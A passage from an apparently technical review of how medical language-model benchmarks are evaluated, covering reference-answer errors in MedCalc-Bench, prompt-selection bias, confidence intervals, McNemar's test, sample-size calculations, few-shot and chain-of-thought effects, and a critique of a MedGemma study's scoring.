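HeadQA leaves much less room for improvement than MedCalc-Bench. With MIPROv2's prompts, the six models scored between 82.5% and the low nineties. A model that already scores 90% cannot gain 14 points from any prompt, so equal percentage-point gains on the two benchmarks are not equivalent. Some researchers therefore divide the gain by the headroom, the difference between the baseline score and 100%, to get a "normalised gain". The tasks also differ, since HeadQA mainly tests medical knowledge, while MedCalc-Bench requires the model to find several values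 in a note and put them into a formula.

Many of the reference answers behind the MedCalc-Bench scores also appear to be wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, published in December 2025, describes an audit in which five copies of a checking program reviewed all 1,047 test items. At least four of the five flagged 279 items (26.6%) as suspicious, and human reviewers agreed with the program in all seven reported reviews. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) lists more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators. One calculator converted fentanyl patch doses to morphine equivalents with a factor of 0.13 instead of 2.4, about 18 times too low.

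A model that calculates correctly loses marks on items with wrong reference answers. If 26.6% of the references are wrong and a model never reproduces the errors, it cannot score above about 73%. Both prompts were scored against the same references, so these errors do not explain Claude's rise from 21.0% to 35.3%. The true gain could be larger than 14.3 points, though, because some answers that the reasoning corrected may have earned no credit.

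### Does choosing the best prompt inflate the gain?

Aali and colleagues ran all five prompts on the test questions and took the highest result as each model's best score, which is likely to be somewhat too high. If five prompts all had a true accuracy of 70% on a test with 308 questions, like MedBullets, chance alone would typically move each score by about 2.6 points, and the highest of five independent scores would be about three points too high on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In practice the error is smaller, because each model answers the same questions under every prompt, so the scores tend to rise and fall together.

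In this study, choosing the best prompt for each model has little effect on the average. It gives an average gain of about 6.1 points over the HELM baseline, compared with 5.7 when every model uses zero-shot CoT. The choice can therefore have inflated the average gain by no more than about 0.4 points, and some of that difference may be real, since different prompts may suit different models. The changes in ranking are less secure because they rely on each model's best score on each benchmark, where chance plays a larger part.

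Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the winner's curse in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They tuned prompts for 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, then used the same separate pool of questions to pick the winning prompt and to report its score. The reported scores were too high by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and the tuning method.

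These figures probably overstate the role of luck. Zhang and colleagues' reference score is a weighted average over all the prompts on a shortlist, rather than the score of one chosen prompt. The weights are nearly equal, with a prompt at 40% accuracy getting only about 1.1 times the weight of one at 30%. Part of the difference is therefore the real advantage of a good prompt over an average one. Another comparison in the same tables gives a closer estimate. The researchers repeatedly picked the best prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half. The usual method gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this, which still matters when a paper reports a gain of one or two points.

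*One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared the published scores of embedding models with their scores across a range of plausible prompts, and found that most published scores were above the median. The paper calls this "prompt hacking", but it does not require any intent to mislead. The paper notes that a developer may simply have reported the prompt that worked best during development. Similarly, *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) argues that the top score on a leaderboard tends to reflect some luck as well as the model's ability.

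### How much a score can vary by chance

A test score is only an estimate, because a different set of equally suitable questions would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. If a model answers a proportion *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation, is

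SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ),

and a 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × SE.

If researchers drew many samples of questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy on the whole pool.

If a model gets 40 of 80 diagnostic cases right, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 80), or 5.6 points. The 95% confidence interval is 50% plus or minus 11 points, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 61%. Halving the interval takes four times as many cases. At 50% accuracy, 320 cases give plus or minus 5.5 points and 1,000 cases give plus or minus 3.1.

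Aali and colleagues calculated their intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the test questions at random, with replacement, and records how much the score changes. These intervals are close to those the formula gives. They were about four to six points either side of the score on MedBullets, and about two on HeadQA, which had more questions and higher scores. A gain of one or two points on MedBullets is therefore weak evidence on its own.

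The formula assumes that the questions are independent. This fails when several questions concern the same patient, because a model that misreads the note may get all of them wrong. Miller calls such groups of questions clusters, and the standard error has to account for the correlation between scores within each cluster. This correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages. A medical test with 1,000 questions about 100 patients may therefore be little more informative than one with a few hundred unrelated questions.

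Researchers often leave out other sources of variation too. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a 2026 study by Messing found that typical reported standard errors were 40 to 60% too small.

### Comparing two methods on the same cases

When two methods answer the same questions, McNemar's test (1947) compares them using only the cases that exactly one method gets right. Cases that both get right or both get wrong don't help determine which method is better. Checking whether the two methods' confidence intervals overlap wastes information because it ignores which questions each method got right.

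Suppose a researcher tests a baseline and a new prompt on the same 200 cases:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt right | 112 | 22 |
| New prompt wrong | 8 | 58 |

The baseline scores 60% (120 of 200) and the new prompt 67% (134 of 200). Let *b* be the number of cases that only the new prompt gets right and *c* the number that only the baseline gets right. The test statistic is

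χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

Here the test statistic is (22 − 8)² / (22 + 8), or 6.5. If the two methods were equally accurate, a value this large would occur about 1% of the time (*p* = 0.011), below the usual 5% threshold. If the researcher ignored the pairing and treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of 200 cases, the same seven-point difference would give *p* = 0.15, which is not significant.

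The paired results also provide a confidence interval for the difference. With *n* cases, its standard error is

SE = √( [ (*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)² ] / *n* ).

In the example, the standard error is 2.7 points, so the 95% interval for the new prompt's seven-point advantage runs from 1.7 to 12.3 points. The interval is more useful to a hospital than the *p*-value because it shows that the real gain could be trivial or substantial.

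When *b* + *c* is small, the χ² formula is only approximate, and researchers often switch to an exact version. It asks how often *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as the observed cases. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, showed that this version is too cautious. In 9,595 simulated situations with up to 100 pairs, where the test was allowed a false-positive rate of 5%, the exact version averaged only 2%. They recommend the "mid-*p*" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact *p*-value:

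*p*(mid) = *p*(exact) − C(*b* + *c*, *b*) / 2^(*b* + *c*),

where C(*b* + *c*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* cases out of *b* + *c*. It averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The choice can change a conclusion. In one of their examples, 161 myeloma patients received further treatment after a stem cell transplant; 16 gained a complete response and six lost one. The exact version gives *p* = 0.053 and the mid-*p* version gives 0.035.

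Aali and colleagues used the exact version of the test on pooled results, so they are more likely to have missed a real difference than to have found a false one.

### How many cases a comparison needs

A non-significant result does not show that two methods are equally good, since the test may have been too small to detect a difference. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

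For two methods that each answer every case once, Miller's formula for the necessary number of cases becomes

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − δ²) / δ²,

where δ is the true difference in accuracy and *d* is the proportion of cases on which exactly one method is right. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 to 80% power. The term *d* − δ² is the variance of the difference on a single case. That difference is 1 when only the new method is right, −1 when only the baseline is right and 0 otherwise, so its square averages *d* and its own average is δ.

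Suppose a new method is four points better and the two methods differ in correctness on 20% of cases. Then

*n* = 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0016) / 0.0016 ≈ 970.

If the methods had been tested on different cases, with accuracies of 60% and 64%, each would have needed about 2,300.

| True difference | Methods differ on 10% of cases | On 20% | On 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,950 cases | 3,920 | 5,880 |
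| 4 points | 480 | 970 | 1,460 |
| 8 points | 115 | 240 | 360 |

The formula also gives the smallest difference that a test of a given size can reliably detect. If two methods differ on 20% of cases, the minimum is about 13 points for 80 cases, seven points for the 308 questions in MedBullets and 3.5 points for the 1,273 in MedQA. If they differed on only 10% of MedQA questions, the minimum would still be about 2.5 points. The 1.7-point lead of ensemble refinement over a plain vote in Med-PaLM 2 is smaller than both MedQA minimums.

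Researchers can estimate *d* by running both methods on a few dozen development cases before the real test. Even a small change to the prompt can produce a large *d*, because two prompts with the same accuracy can get quite different questions right.

Small tests also exaggerate the differences they detect. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) simulated a 500-item test of two models that disagreed on 10% of items, with a true gain of two points. The test detected the gain only about a quarter of the time. When it did, the observed gain averaged 1.9 times the true one, because a gain was large enough to be significant only if chance had inflated it. With 2,000 items, the test detected the gain nearly 80% of the time, and the exaggeration fell to 1.1 times. A small clinical study that reports a large, barely significant gain may therefore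 have found a real effect but reported it at roughly twice its true size.

### Rules for a fair comparison

Statistical analysis cannot fix a comparison in which one method had an advantage from the start. The most common advantage is extra tuning. If researchers revise their own method 20 times but take the baseline prompt from an older paper, the difference in scores partly reflects the extra revisions. The baseline should be revised the same number of times, using the same development cases.

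The cases used to choose a prompt have to be separate from the test cases, so that the choice doesn't inflate the score. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this holds even though changing a prompt does not train the model. When cases are too scarce for a permanent split, researchers can divide them at random, choose the prompt on one part, score it on the other and repeat this many times. The average score estimates how well this procedure for choosing a prompt will work on new cases, which a hospital needs to know if it tunes its own prompt.

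The scoring program should also be able to read both methods' answers equally well. Unread answers probably explain the 42-point gain that Kojima and colleagues measured on StrategyQA. Researchers should report how many of each method's answers the program could not read, and check a sample by hand. The limit on output length and the order of the answer options can also distort scores, as tests of Google's MedGemma have shown. If the new method makes many model calls per case, one of the baselines should be allowed the same amount of computation.

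Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a single run adds noise of its own. Miller separates the two sources. If a model answers each of *n* questions *K* times and the researcher averages the scores, the variance of the final score is

( *V* + *W*/*K* ) / *n*,

where *V* is the variation in difficulty between questions and *W* is the average variation between answers to the same question. Repeated runs reduce only *W*. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four runs by half, but even an unlimited number would cut it by no more than two thirds. It would be a mistake to count 200 questions answered five times as 1,000 questions.

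Averaging scores over repeated runs is especially useful in paired comparisons. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that variation between answers to the same question usually added more noise than variation between questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of single runs needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. Averaging scores is different from self-consistency, which changes the method being tested.

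Many researchers instead set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. Aali and colleagues did this and ran each prompt once. This makes results easier to reproduce, but Miller advises against it as a way to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a question the model would otherwise get right 60% of the time may become one it always gets right, and a question it would get right 40% of the time may become one it always gets wrong. This turns variation between answers to the same question into variation between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce. The intervals Aali and colleagues report also leave out variation from the prompt search, since another run of an optimiser might have found a better or worse prompt.

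A study that makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance. With 20 comparisons between equally good methods and a 5% threshold, we would expect one false positive on average. To limit this, researchers can name their main comparison in advance or apply a stricter threshold. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for statistical tests of this kind, reanalysed a public comparison of several models. After correction for multiple comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

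When a language model grades free-text answers, its mistakes can create a gain where none exists. Suppose two methods both diagnose 60% of cases correctly, and the grader accepts 95% of correct answers from either. It wrongly accepts 5% of the incorrect answers from the baseline, but 15% of those from the new method, because that method writes longer and more persuasive explanations. The measured scores are

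- baseline: 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 40% = 59%
- new method: 0.95 × 60% + 0.15 × 40% = 63%

A larger test would only make this false four-point gain look more certain. Researchers can prevent such false gains by giving the grader the final diagnosis without the explanation, hiding which method produced it, and having clinicians check a sample of verdicts from each method separately.

The risk increases when a grader also guides the tuning. *Asking the Right Questions* (2025) studied templates that doctors use when they consult a specialist. It used DSPy to tune the prompts for each model against a grader based on OpenAI's o3, which penalised missing elements and excessive length. This can improve the templates, but it can also tailor the prompts to whatever that particular grader rewards. Having clinicians, or at least a different grader, score the final templates can show whether that has happened.

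## When do worked examples help, and when do they mislead?

Few-shot prompting with five worked examples was the best simple baseline for Llama-3.1-8B in the study by You and colleagues, but five examples lowered o1-preview's score on MedQA. The effect depends largely on whether the examples provide information about the task that the model could not infer from the question.

### What examples can convey

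A worked example can show the model the answer format (a single letter, or a form with eight fields), the allowed labels, and how specific the answer should be ("thyroiditis" or "subacute thyroiditis"). If it includes an explanation, it also shows a way of reasoning.

Worked examples rarely supply missing medical knowledge. If a model has not learned that an inflamed thyroid takes up little iodine, solved cases about asthma and kidney stones will not help it with a case that depends on that fact. A solved case about another thyroid disease might, which is one reason to pick examples by their similarity to the question, as Medprompt does.

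Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MTCMB*, tested models on several traditional Chinese medicine tasks, with and without examples. The table shows three of them: answering 4,800 multiple-choice exam questions, extracting information from 100 case records into a fixed form, and naming the disease and syndrome in 100 cases. Each cell gives the score without examples, then with them.

| Model | Exam questions | Extraction | Disease and syndrome labels |
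|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.2 → 74.3 | 52 → 78 | 35.0 → 34.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 59.6 → 63.0 | 69 → 79 | 12.8 → 38.5 |
| Qwen-Max | 90.5 → 90.4 | 51 → 80 | 30.0 → 40.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.2 → 91.0 | 87 → 83 | 39.3 → 41.3 |

Examples barely changed the exam scores, except for Claude's. On extraction, where the score depends on how closely the output matches a reference text, the four models scored between 51 and 87 without examples and between 78 and 83 with them. The weakest model gained the most and the strongest lost a little, which would make sense if the examples mainly taught the expected wording and layout. Claude's score on the labels tripled, to about the level of the other models. The examples probably showed it which labels the test accepts, since a handful of cases is unlikely to have taught it to diagnose.

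Examples can also disrupt an answer format that the model already handles. When Kong and colleagues added examples, the medical model Baichuan-M1's score fell from 79.8% to 28.5% on another set of exam questions. It still scored 80.9% with examples on the larger exam set, so the drop probably came from the format of its answers.

### Examples as reference points: Parkinson disease

Examples may help models interpret clinical measurements, because a raw number means little without something to compare it with. In *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Parkinson Disease Diagnosis*, Shin, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to distinguish people with Parkinson disease from healthy controls using ten measurements per person, including movement scores, a smell test and brain-scan readings.

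The prompts contained zero to three pairs of examples, each with one patient and one healthy person. The researchers presented the measurements as sentences or as a table, and for the two Llama models they also tried adding the markers that those models use to separate parts of a prompt. The test set had 122 people, 99 of them with the disease. A second set had 31 people who joined the research programme later.

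| Model | Best layout | Best number of pairs | Accuracy, 122 people | Correct, 31 later people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Table with markers | 3 | 99.2% | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Markers | 2 | 99.2% | 30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sentences or table | 2 | 99.2% | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Table | 1 | 98.4% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | Sentences | 0 | 97.5% | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Table | 2 | 95.1% | 26 |
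| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Sentences or table | 2 | 93.8% | 28 |

Six of the seven models did best with at least one pair, and GPT-4o did best with none. No single layout suited every model. Shin and colleagues found that the markers substantially affected the accuracy and stability of the Llama models, so an unsuitable layout could make examples seem less or more helpful than they are.

The 99.2% makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers chose each model's best setting from eight combinations of layout and examples (16 for Llama), using the same 122 people they used to report its accuracy. The main results leave out the scores for the other combinations, so they don't show how much the examples added.

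Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 97.5% with the same ten measurements. It made three errors among 122 people, while the best language models made one. Even if logistic regression also made that same error, the exact paired test gives *p* = 0.5.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini, a small model, on 1,052 cases helped it more than putting two pairs of examples in the prompt. The fine-tuned model scored 99.2% on the test set and got all 31 later people right; with the examples in its prompt, it got 26 right.

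### When examples shift the answer: pathogens and diseases

Khalid, Wölker and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking large language models for pathogen–disease classification in post-acute infection syndromes* that examples usually made models worse. The models had to decide from a paper's title and abstract whether it linked a given pathogen to a given disease. The researchers tested 16 open models on 994 abstracts, using prompts with no examples, three examples, six examples, or a CoT instruction without examples.

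About 70% of the abstracts contained no link, so a model could score 70% by always answering "unrelated". The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2.

Sensitivity is the share of real links the model finds, and specificity is the share of unrelated abstracts it correctly rejects. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| Model | No examples | Three | Six | CoT |
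|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 81% | 77% | 72% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81% | 75% | 79% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 66% | 64% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 57% | 58% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (reasoning) | 77% | 77% | 80% | 73% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 71% | 77% | 81% | 71% |

Adding three examples lowered the scores of 12 of the 16 models, and CoT lowered the scores of 11. Four of the five reasoning models did better with six examples than with none. Examples had the opposite effect on o1-preview on exam questions, so it is not safe to assume that reasoning models don't need them.

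For several models, the examples led to too many positive answers. With three examples, Llama-3.1-8B found 94% of the real links, up from 66%, but its specificity fell from 82% to 20%. The choice of examples may have contributed. Khalid and colleagues took them from abstracts that annotators had marked as describing a significant, non-significant or spurious link. Only 13% of the abstracts were marked this way, so the prompt contained no example of the unmarked abstracts that made up most of the test. They acknowledge that they did not control for the quality of the examples.

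Some of the losses also involved unreadable answers. Each model had to return its verdict in a fixed format, and the share of Qwen2.5-72B's answers that broke the format rose from 1.1% without examples to 10.8% with three and 25.8% with CoT. The scores in the table exclude these answers. The researchers report that counting them as incorrect lowered no score they checked by more than one point. But if 10.8% of Qwen's answers became errors, spread evenly over both classes, its score would fall from 75% to about 67%. The paper also describes the rule as counting unreadable answers as "unrelated", which fits the small drop better.

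The reference labels are uncertain too. A second annotator relabelled 200 of the abstracts and agreed with the original labels on 75% of them. Differences of a few points between prompts therefore deserve little weight, but a fall from 74% to 57% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

### MedGemma and the pull of option A

In March 2026, Sadanandan and Behzadan published the most detailed test of examples on a medical model, *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*. They ran the four-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, Google's family of medical models, on 4,183 MedMCQA questions at temperature zero, with three examples in each few-shot prompt.

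| Prompt | Accuracy | Position bias | Share of answers that were A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 47.6% | 0.137 | 45.9% |
| Question and options only | 43.0% | 0.096 | 41.2% |
| Zero-shot CoT | 41.9% | 0.275 | 52.3% |
| Few-shot CoT | 40.8% | 0.413 | 68.4% |
| Few-shot | 35.7% | 0.472 | 76.0% |

The correct answer was A for 32.2% of the questions, so a program that always chose A would have come within four points of MedGemma's few-shot score.

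Position bias measures how far the model's mix of letters departs from the correct mix. The paper defines it as

bias = ¼ Σᵢ |*P*(model chooses *i*) − *P*(*i* is correct)|,

summed over the four letters. Applied to the published shares of each letter, this formula gives 0.069 for direct answering and 0.219 for few-shot prompting, about half the printed values. The bias roughly triples either way.

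The examples may not have helped because MedGemma had already learned the format. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) states that Google trained it on about 183,000 MedMCQA questions. Three more examples would have added little, but they could still have biased its answers. For instance, if all three answers were A, the model might have copied that pattern.

Sadanandan and Behzadan designed five further prompts that could have tested this. One used randomly chosen examples, one balanced the correct answer letters across the examples, and one took examples from the same medical specialty as the question. The other two reordered the original examples. They report no results for any of the five, so the paper cannot show whether better examples would have prevented the loss. It is also unclear how they chose the original three examples, because the main text describes them as "curated" but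 the appendix describes random sampling.

Evidence from other models is mixed on whether the selection and order of examples matter. In 2023, Nori and colleagues found that GPT-4 did no better with examples picked by clinicians than with random ones. Sadanandan and Behzadan cite earlier work by Lu and colleagues in which changing only the order of the examples materially changed accuracy.

### Did MedGemma really change 59% of its answers?

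Sadanandan and Behzadan also rearranged the options in each question in four ways. The model's answer changed for an average of 59.1% of the questions.

| Change to the options | Accuracy | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | |
| Random shuffle | 27.3% | 57.8% |
| Every option moved by one place | 20.2% | 72.9% |
| Every option moved by two places | 21.9% | 69.7% |
| Only the wrong options swapped | 47.6% | 36.1% |

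These results conflict with another experiment in the same paper, in which the model answered 1,000 of the questions with the answer options in four different orders. The researchers translated each letter back to the option it stood for. Average accuracy was 45.1%, and the answers agreed 70% of the time. A majority vote over the four orders reached 49.0%.

A scoring error could explain the conflict. Suppose the correct answer, subacute thyroiditis, moves from C to D and the model now answers D. The diagnosis is the same, but a program that compares only letters would record a changed answer. If the program also still treated C as correct, it would mark D wrong. That would explain why accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing when every option moved, and why it stayed at 47.6% when the correct option kept its place.

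This is an inference from the published numbers. Some of the sensitivity to position is real, since the paper quotes a case where the model kept answering B after the option labelled B had changed. But the 59.1% should not be used to estimate how often MedGemma picks a different option until someone has rescored the answers by content.

### Reading the letters' probabilities

Cloze scoring obtains an answer without generating any text. The model processes the question and options, and a program reads the probability of each letter as the next token. It selects

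*â* = argmax *P*(*i* | prompt), for *i* in {A, B, C, D}.

If the probabilities for the thyroid case were 0.20, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.01, the answer would be C. The remaining 0.14 belongs to other tokens, such as "The", and the program ignores it.

This method scored 51.8% with the small MedGemma model, 4.2 points more than direct answering, and its position bias was only 0.013. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the model contains more knowledge than its generated text shows, and that generating and reading answers loses some of it.

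Some gap is plausible, but its size is puzzling. At temperature zero, a model always generates its most probable token. If that token is a letter, direct answering and cloze scoring must give the same answer to the same prompt. They can differ only if the model begins with something other than a letter, the program misreads the output, or the prompts are not identical. Only 1.4% of the direct answers were unreadable, so these alone cannot explain a gap of 4.2 points.

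The argument is weaker still for the larger, 27-billion-parameter model. It scored 64.5% on 1,000 MedMCQA questions with cloze scoring and 38.2% on PubMedQA when generating answers. The researchers compare these two scores, but the 26-point difference mixes the effect of the scoring method with the effect of using a different test.

By contrast, Google's own MedMCQA results for generated answers are higher than the cloze scores. The *MedGemma Technical Report* gives 55.7% for the small model, and the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives 70.2% for the large one. The set-ups differ, but these figures show that generated answers do not have to score lower than cloze answers.

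### Was it the reasoning or the scoring?

Zero-shot CoT scored 5.7 points lower than direct answering. The two prompts differed in correctness on 1,262 questions: CoT turned 750 correct answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into correct ones. McNemar's test gives

χ² = (750 − 512)² / (750 + 512) = 44.9.

If the two prompts were equally accurate, a difference this large would arise about twice in 100 billion tests, so chance is not a credible explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the loss is 4.0 to 7.3 points.

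However, the same counts give accuracies of 54.1% for direct answering and 48.4% for CoT, while the main results report 47.6% and 41.9%. The gap between the prompts is the same, but the two sets of figures must come from different runs or scoring rules.

Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute the loss to the reasoning. They suggest that MedGemma has already learned patterns of medical reasoning, and that making it reason step by step replaces them with something less reliable. In a sample of 200 answers that the reasoning harmed, they found misapplied knowledge in 34.5% and self-contradiction in 25.6%.

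But the researchers also limited each output to 256 tokens, which is short for a chain that discusses four options in turn, and a program took the first valid letter as the answer. In their leading example, about a baby with curd-like white patches in the mouth, the model began with "A) Tuberculosis", which it called rare in children, and moved on to B. The output was cut off before it reached D, candidiasis, the correct answer. The paper records this as choosing A, although the model had not chosen an answer yet.

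The researchers argue that unreadable answers cannot explain the loss, because they made up only 2.1% of the CoT outputs and 1.4% of the direct ones. These figures don't rule out that explanation, because the program counted the cut-off answer about the baby as readable after finding an "A" in it. The same mistake would also help explain why the share of A answers rose with CoT. In the two other chains the paper quotes at length, the recorded answer is again A, and the quoted text stops before a conclusion.

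*Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) partly supports both explanations. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, CoT lowered MedGemma's average accuracy by 6.6 points for the small model and 16.2 for the large one. When the researchers rewrote suitable questions to require a short answer in words, graded by another language model, the loss shrank to 0.4 points for the small model and 6.7 for the large one. Much of the harm may therefore come from having to produce a readable letter after a chain of reasoning, although the large model still lost accuracy when it didn't have to give a letter.

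A few additional runs could separate these explanations:

1. Raise the limit to about 2,000 tokens, record how many chains finish, and read only the letter after a fixed closing phrase. If most of the loss disappears, the limit and the program caused it.
2. Let the model finish its reasoning, then apply cloze scoring to the final answer. Apply it to the direct prompt as well, so that the program reads both answers in the same way. A loss that remains would have to come from the reasoning.
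3. Have clinicians read a random sample of the 750 harmed answers in full and count how many state a wrong conclusion.
4. Run the five missing few-shot prompts, and rotate the correct letters in the examples. If the model's preference for A follows the letters in the examples, the examples caused it.
5. Have the large model generate answers to the same 1,000 MedMCQA questions used for its cloze score.

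## Which medical questions benefit from step-by-step reasoning?

A common hypothesis is that step-by-step reasoning helps when a model has to derive the answer and adds little when it only has to recall a fact. Deriving an answer includes calculating a value, working out the order of events, and finding the one option that satisfies several constraints. Clinical calculation largely fits this hypothesis, but ordinary exam questions fit it poorly, partly because reasoning can also help a model recall facts.

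Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) give examples of both kinds of question in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*. One recall question is which element causes "blind staggers", a form of poisoning in livestock. The answer is selenium, and reaching it takes no intermediate reasoning.

For derivation, take a patient note from Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *MedCalc-Bench*, the paper that introduced the calculation benchmark of that name. The patient has a total cholesterol of 215 mg/dL, an HDL cholesterol of 10 and triglycerides of 385, and the question asks for the LDL cholesterol. The formula is

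LDL = total cholesterol − HDL − triglycerides / 5,

so the answer is 215 − 10 − 77 = 128 mg/dL. Once a model has written "385 / 5 = 77", only two subtractions remain. Even this question involves some recall, since the model has to know the formula.

Many exam cases require inference but no arithmetic. In one example from Thapa and colleagues, a mechanic repairing a tractor becomes breathless and sweaty, with wheezing and constricted pupils. The model has to infer organophosphate pesticide poisoning and then choose the treatment, atropine and pralidoxime.

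### Mathematics and logic gain the most

The best-known general evidence comes from Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?* They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that together made 1,218 comparisons between CoT and direct answering.

| Type of task | Average gain from CoT |
|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning, such as sorting words or tracking objects | 14.2 points |
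| Mathematics | 12.3 points |
| Logic | 6.9 points |
| All other types | 0.7 points |

They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, while questions about everyday knowledge and reading comprehension showed little or no gain. On MMLU, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

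An equals sign is a marker of questions that benefit from step-by-step reasoning, but evaluators can't use it to sort questions in advance because it may appear only after the model starts calculating.

Sprague and colleagues also investigated why CoT helps. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program for a mathematics problem. The model then either answered directly from the plan or worked through it step by step. In a third version, ordinary software ran the plan. Working through the plan usually beat answering directly, and the software usually beat both. CoT therefore seems to help on these problems mainly by improving how the model carries out the steps and keeps track of the results.

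### Many models reason without being asked

Measuring what reasoning adds has become harder since 2024, because many models write out their reasoning even when prompted for the answer alone. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) gives the example of Mathstral, a mathematics model that writes a full solution when given only the problem.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much this matters. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in the "direct" condition. They therefore compared two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, they asked the model for its final answer without any working. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and let the model add at most 16 tokens.

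Across 29 open models, 43% of the requested answers on GSM8K were longer than 16 tokens, and 63% of these long answers contained a reasoning step. The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model tested with its built-in reasoning off. On 398 competition mathematics problems, it scored 2.7 points higher with CoT than with requested answers and 16.0 points higher than with forced answers.

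A simple formula explains most of the difference. If *w* is the share of requested answers that are long, *C* is the accuracy with CoT and *F* is the accuracy of forced answers, then

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − *w*) × (*C* − *F*).

For Qwen4-Max, *w* was 0.79, which gives (1 − 0.79) × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the observed 2.7. A small gain from a CoT prompt can therefore mean that the model was already reasoning, not that reasoning doesn't help. The 2.7-point figure is relevant to deciding whether to add the instruction, and the 16-point figure to deciding whether to suppress reasoning to save money.

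Few-shot prompting can look harmful when the examples show only answers, because they stop the model from reasoning. Five such examples cut the share of long GSM8K answers from 43.7% to 4.0%. They lowered average accuracy by 5.7 points when models were free to reason, but raised it by 2.9 points when they had to answer without reasoning.

None of the benchmarks in the study was medical. The formula also failed on HotpotQA, where questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages and many answers are long names. The median gain from CoT there was only 0.7 points.

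### Clinical calculation

MedCalc-Bench is the closest medical equivalent of the mathematics tests. Khandekar and colleagues chose 55 popular calculators from the website MDCalc and collected 1,047 patient notes, with at most 20 for each calculator. Thirty-six of the calculators use equations, and the other 19 use rules that add up points, as in a stroke-risk score. Most equation answers must be within 5% of the reference, while dates and rule-based scores must match it exactly.

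Each question requires the model to recall the formula or rule, find the right values in the note, and do the arithmetic. The table shows accuracy with direct answering, with zero-shot CoT, and with CoT plus one solved example for the same calculator.

| Calculator type | Cases | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory values | 327 | 14% → 26% → 52% | 18% → 34% → 42% |
| Physical measurements | 240 | 35% → 71% → 78% | 33% → 66% → 56% |
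| Dates | 60 | 38% → 48% → 47% | 8% → 25% → 30% |
| Drug doses | 40 | 15% → 40% → 38% | 13% → 20% → 23% |
| Risk scores | 240 | 15% → 28% → 34% | 16% → 18% → 28% |
| Severity scores | 80 | 15% → 15% → 28% | 14% → 16% → 28% |
| Diagnostic scores | 60 | 20% → 28% → 53% | 33% → 37% → 45% |
| All | 1,047 | 21% → 38% → 51% | 21% → 36% → 39% |

Reasoning helped most with physical measurements, such as correcting the QT interval for heart rate. It helped much less with the rule-based scores in the last three categories, where it raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy by only 2 to 3 points. Adding a solved example raised accuracy by another 8 to 11 points. Working step by step doesn't help much if the model can't reproduce how many points each finding is worth, which the example shows.

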